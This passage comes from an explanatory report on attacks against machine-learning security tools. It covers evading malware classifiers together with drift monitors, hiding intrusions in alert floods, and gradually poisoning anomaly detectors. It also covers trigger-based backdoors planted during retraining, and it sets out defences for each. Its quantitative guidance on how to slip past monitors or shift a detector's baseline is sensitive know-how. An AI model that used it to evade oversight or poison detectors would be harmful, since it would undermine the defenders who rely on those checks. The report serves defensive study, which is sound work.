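A more important limit is that the researchers worked in feature space, changing only the lists of numbers that the models received. They did not build modified apps, and some of the altered lists may not match any app that installs and runs. The rules for valid inputs also removed almost every change made by one of the two attack methods, so that method's near-zero success does not measure how well the models resist attack. The study shows that older models were more sensitive to altered inputs, but it does not show how often real malware would evade them.

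A team can check its exposure by keeping versions of its model that are one, six and twelve months old and testing each on the same modified malware that still works. If the older versions miss much more of it, the team has a reason to update more often.

### Getting past a classifier and a drift monitor

Rejection is another obstacle for attackers, because malware that fools a classifier may still look unusual enough for an analyst to examine. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues at the University of Toronto (not the team that designed CADE) attacked a neural-network classifier and a drift monitor together. The monitor was either CADE, which measures a sample's distance from the centre of each known class, or a version of Transcendent that measures the sample's distance from the boundary between classes.

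In this experiment, analysts examined the 500 samples that the monitor ranked as most unusual in a month's set of 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the malware benign and the monitor did not rank it among those 500. The simulated attacker knew a tenth of the training data and used it to build stand-in models. The attacker could add content to a file but not remove any, since removal might break the file. For Windows files, this meant the attacker could change only 17 of 2,381 features.

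Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. The smallest changes got 78% of the Windows malware past it, and the largest got all of it past. Adding up to 50 features got 72% of the Android malware past, and adding up to 500 got 99% past.

With CADE, however, the combined success rate could fall as the changes grew. Large changes produced feature values unlike anything in the training data, and CADE's autoencoder placed those files far from the benign centre. With Transcendent, large changes often helped the attacker.

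To see why, suppose a simplified model places every file on a line, with the boundary at 0, malware below it, and benign files between 1 and 3, centred on 2. Malware that an attacker moves to 2 looks like a typical benign file under both CADE and Transcendent. Malware at 10 is eight units from the benign centre, so CADE flags it. But it is also farther from the boundary than any real benign file, so Transcendent treats it as very clearly benign.

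CADE's advantage varied. In the Android tests, the attack success rate could fall when the limit on added features rose from 50 to 100, then rise again when the attacker could choose from a wider set of useful features. Large changes also reduced success less for attackers who built their own autoencoder and aimed for the benign centre than for those who aimed only to fool a classifier.

These results favour combining monitors that measure different things. If analysts examine every file that either monitor flags, an attacker has to move malware well past the boundary without moving it too far from the benign centre. The Toronto team did not test this combination. It could double the analysts' work, because two lists of 500 could contain up to 1,000 different files. If analysts can still examine only 500, each monitor can flag only about 250 and becomes easier to evade.

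The monitor should also use a different representation of files from the classifier's. On Windows files, Transcendent was much easier to evade when it used the classifier's internal representation than when it used an autoencoder's. Training an autoencoder like CADE's pushes malware and benign files far apart, while an ordinary classifier only has to put them on opposite sides of a boundary.

### The tradeoff between accuracy and robustness

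Hardening a model against evasion can make it less accurate in ordinary use. Hoffman, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, explains that a model uses any pattern that improves its predictions, including patterns an attacker can easily fake. Training the model to ignore those patterns makes it harder to evade, but the model then no longer uses information that was helpful in most cases.

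In security, both kinds of failure let attacks through. Hoffman gives the example of a detector that looks for traffic between malware and the servers that control it. Training on disguised traffic may help the detector recognise the disguise but make it worse at spotting undisguised malware traffic. The defender must then choose between protection from ordinary attackers and from those who study the model.

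Because of drift, defenders must balance speed against careful supervision at every update. They need new data to keep up with new attacks, but attackers can tamper with that data, and supervision slows the update. One vendor's choice can also affect customers with very different needs. A vendor that mostly defends against ordinary criminals may tune its model for them and leave a government customer exposed to a more capable attacker.

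The size of the tradeoff in security is uncertain. Hoffman acknowledges that only a tiny fraction of robustness research studies security tools. Attackers are also constrained, because altered malware still has to work and an intrusion has to succeed at several steps. Hoffman notes that laboratory evasion attacks often break the malware or fail against other tools, so vendors who used machine learning alongside those tools did not generally regard such attacks as a significant threat.

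Some designs let a team choose which attacks to resist. A "monotonic" classifier learns only signs that a file is malicious, so adding harmless-looking material cannot lower the file's score. The Toronto attackers could only add to files, which suggests that such a classifier would resist them, though other kinds of evasion might still work. Monotonic classifiers are also less accurate overall. At the time of Hoffman's analysis, Microsoft's antivirus service used three monotonic models alongside other detectors.

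Hoffman recommends diversity and redundancy for the same reason, but using several models does not help much if they have all learned the same misleading pattern. A model that reads a file's contents is better paired with a sandbox that observes what the file does than with a second model that reads the same contents.

### Acting during a flood of legitimate alerts

An attacker may not need to fool the detector if analysts are too busy to read its alerts. The attacker would still need a way into the target and some idea of when its analysts will be busy. Software release dates are often public, as was the move to home working in 2020, so an attacker could anticipate the extra alerts that such changes cause. Alerts about AI coding agents could keep analysts busy for longer.

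If analysts pick 190 of the 1,090 daily alerts at random, as in the backup-program example, they have only a 17% chance of picking a given alert about a real intruder. Even though the detector worked correctly, the intruder will probably have at least another day before anyone investigates.

The closest evidence comes from alert floods that attackers create on purpose. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) describes two tools, Stick and Snot, that used the public rules of the intrusion detector Snort to generate traffic matching them. According to the paper, attackers may use such a flood to hide a real attack. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) adds that the flood can overload the sensor, which may then lose alerts or stop working.

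These tools worked against hand-written rules. Their existence does not show how often attackers wait for legitimate activity to cause a flood. The increase in password guessing at the Politecnico di Torino during lockdown is not evidence that they do, because the attackers may not have known or cared how busy the analysts were.

A flood of alerts from legitimate activity could be harder to handle than an artificial one, because analysts have a believable innocent explanation for the whole batch. The best defence is to group alerts that share a program, account and destination, and to give each group to one analyst as a single case, so that the other analysts can investigate the remaining alerts. In the backup example, grouping most of the 900 extra alerts would return the queue to roughly its old size.

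Throttling, which limits how many similar alerts reach analysts, has a similar effect but can hide an attack that resembles the flood. The software should therefore store every alert it holds back, and analysts should check each group of alerts for unexpected accounts or destinations.

### Gradually shifting what counts as normal

An adaptive detector updates its model of normal activity from the activity it observes. An attacker who can produce some of that activity may be able to shift the model gradually. The attacker does not need access to the training system or the ability to change existing data, but must avoid raising alarms.

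*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes early experiments with traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites. The detector applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to traffic volumes on 54 links. Normal traffic stayed close to four of these directions, and the detector reported traffic that departed from them. A simulated attacker who controlled one site sent irregular extra traffic along one route while the detector was learning. The detector came to accept large variations on that route, which helped to hide a later flood of traffic meant to disrupt a service.

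Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of such floods. Adding an average of 4% to traffic on the affected links doubled that share, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. In a slower version, known as "boiling frog" poisoning, the attacker increased the volume by 5% a week, and the chance of evasion reached 50% after three weeks.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011) that the slow attack worked even though the detector discarded flagged traffic before each weekly retraining. Each increase was small compared with what the previous week's model had accepted, and the detector therefore left much of the extra traffic in the training data.

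*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence based on robust statistics, the study of how to limit the influence of a few extreme values. Ordinary PCA finds the directions with the greatest variance, which a few extreme readings can inflate. Antidote replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. Suppose ten traffic readings are 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12. If an attacker raises the last one to 40, the variance rises from 1.2 to 83, but the median absolute deviation stays at 1.

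Huang and colleagues report that the method substantially reduced the effect of poisoning. It assumes that most of the data are unpoisoned, so it protects less well if the attacker controls a large share. It can also miss a legitimate change that affects only a few readings.

### How much traffic an attacker needs

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can push a simpler detector. This one averages past events to find a centre, c, and reports any event farther from it than a radius r. When a new event x arrives, the detector updates the centre:

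new c = c + (x − c)/n

Here n is the number of events the detector stores. The most harmful event the detector still accepts lies at the edge of the normal region and moves the centre by r/n. An attacker who controls all new traffic can therefore move the centre any distance, with effort proportional to that distance.

Ordinary traffic pulls the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of accepted events and has already moved the centre by D radii, the average push is ν/n radii and the average pull is (1 − ν) × D/n. The two balance when

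D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker with 10% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.11 radii, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov compared this limit with 20 kinds of attack on web servers, which lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the normal region. To move the centre that far, the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of the attack that needed 15.2%, the attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. These figures are cautious because Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows the model exactly.

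A detector that remembers all past data is harder to shift, because each new event has less effect than the one before. An attacker who controls all new traffic needs about n × (e^D − 1) events to move the centre by D radii, compared with n × D when the detector remembers only the latest n. Moving the centre three radii therefore takes about 19n events instead of 3n, but reaching the farthest web attack, at 0.179 radii, takes only 0.20n instead of 0.18n. The detector would also adapt ever more slowly to legitimate change. After a year, a new week of activity would make up less than 2% of its data.

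Gradual poisoning also has practical limits against neural networks. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports tests on autoencoders that kept training on new sensor data, including data from a water-treatment testbed. On an artificial signal, the number of poisoned readings an attacker needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the attack and depended strongly on the amount of training data. For one part of the signal, neither of the two poisoning methods could hide an attack of significant size.

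### Poisoning the samples chosen for retraining

An attacker may be able to influence which files enter a supervised classifier's training set, because many teams collect samples from public services that accept uploads from anyone. But people or antivirus engines usually label those files before the classifier learns from them, so an attacker cannot teach the model that malware is benign just by submitting it.

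Active learning can increase this influence. The company in the labelling example received 4,000 new apps a month and labelled 200. If an attacker submits 100 strange but harmless apps, they make up only 2.4% of that month's apps. A rule that selects the most unusual apps could pick all 100, which would be half of the apps labelled that month.

The Toronto team tested a form of poisoning that works even when every label is correct. The attacker adds the same small change, called a trigger, to harmless programs. Analysts correctly label these programs benign, and the retrained model learns to associate the trigger with benign programs. The attacker then adds the trigger to malware so that the model will classify it as benign.

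The table compares the share of malware that got past the classifier with and without poisoning. The poisoned tests added 1,000 Windows files or 4,000 Android apps to the training set.

| Change to the malware | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, smallest | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, largest | 100% | 100% |
| Android, up to 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, up to 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

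Poisoning helped most when the attacker could make only small changes to the malware. Large changes already got the malware past the classifier, so poisoning added almost nothing.

When the team also retrained the drift monitor, adding more poisoned samples sometimes made the attack less successful. An autoencoder has to reconstruct each training file, so it must represent different files differently. The space near the benign centre was too small to keep all the poisoned files distinct, so the autoencoder learned to place files with the trigger farther away. This also moved malware with the same trigger away from the centre, making it look more unusual.

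The effect depended on the autoencoder's size. In one Windows test, the autoencoder compressed each file to eight numbers, and the triggered malware's average distance from the benign centre grew from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. When the autoencoder used 128 numbers, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. A team therefore cannot rely on this distance to reveal poisoning. The experiment favoured the attacker in one respect, because every sample the team added for retraining was poisoned.

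Evidence from outside the laboratory is limited. Hoffman mentions a report that someone uploaded mutated versions of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, possibly to poison the data that antivirus companies share. The motive is unconfirmed, and the report does not show that any detector got worse.

One defence is to measure the effect of each training sample before accepting it. Huang and colleagues describe a defender who trained a spam filter with and without each candidate message, tested both versions on messages with known labels, and discarded the candidate if it caused substantially more errors. This stopped every attack that tried to make the filter block legitimate mail by filling spam with ordinary words. When there was no attack, the defence reduced the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly from 98% to 95%, but increased the share of spam it caught from 80%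 to 87%.

This test would probably miss a hidden trigger, because a model with one still performs well on ordinary files. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) proves, for a mathematical model of wide neural networks, that some effective poison also leaves no trace in a common family of statistical checks. A team therefore also needs to know where its data came from.

### What the defences cost in slower adaptation

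Data provenance is a record of each training sample's source, arrival time and label history. If a source turns out to be hostile, the team can remove everything it supplied and train a new model. This is harder with incremental updates, since deleting a sample does not undo its effect on the model. The team has to return to a version from before the poisoning and repeat the later updates without the hostile samples. If the team holds back files of unknown origin, the model adapts more slowly, because some of those files may be the first examples of new malware.

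Limiting each source's share of the training data reduces the harm one attacker can do. By Kloft and Laskov's formula, an attacker with 10% of the traffic could have carried out 5 of their 20 web attacks, and one with 5% could have carried out none. In the labelling example, a limit of 5% would reduce the attacker's share of new labels from 100 labels to 10. But the limit also applies to legitimate sources. If a new service produces 30% of an organisation's traffic but supplies only 5% of the training data, the detector will take longer to accept the service's traffic as normal. The team also has to define a source by something hard to fake, such as a verified customer, because one attacker can use many network addresses.

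A frozen reference model helps reveal slow poisoning. The team keeps an old version of the model, perhaps three months old, and examines events that it flags but the current model accepts. Like a drift monitor's fixed reference period, it can reveal changes too slow to stand out from week to week. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports a similar blind spot in simulated control tasks, where drift was rarely detected below a certain intensity, which varied with the detector and its settings.

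The frozen model slows adaptation if the team blocks each update until someone has explained the differences, but not if it only gives analysts a list of them. The list also grows as legitimate activity changes, so the team has to replace the frozen model from time to time, preferably with a version whose training data it has since checked.

With delayed acceptance, the detector waits before learning from new activity. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours, measuring the false positive rate, and stopping updates if it rises too far. In their experiment, the normal rate was 0.1% and the limit was 0.5%. A day is long enough to measure false positives on a busy network, but seldom enough to discover a careful intruder. A two-week delay would give analysts more time, but the organisation with the new backup program would get 900 extra false alerts a day, or 12,600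 in total, unless the team added a narrow exception.

A rule that stops updates when false positives rise may freeze the model just when it needs to adapt, because a legitimate software release also raises false positives. An attacker could even trigger the freeze deliberately and then work on evading a model that no longer changes. Operators should therefore investigate each freeze promptly.

A team can limit these delays by setting the wait according to how well it can verify each change. If a release appears in the change log, comes from the expected supplier and behaves as it did in testing, the detector can learn its activity within a day. For unexplained activity, the detector can wait weeks. However, an attacker who compromises a trusted supplier could use the faster route to get malicious activity accepted as normal.
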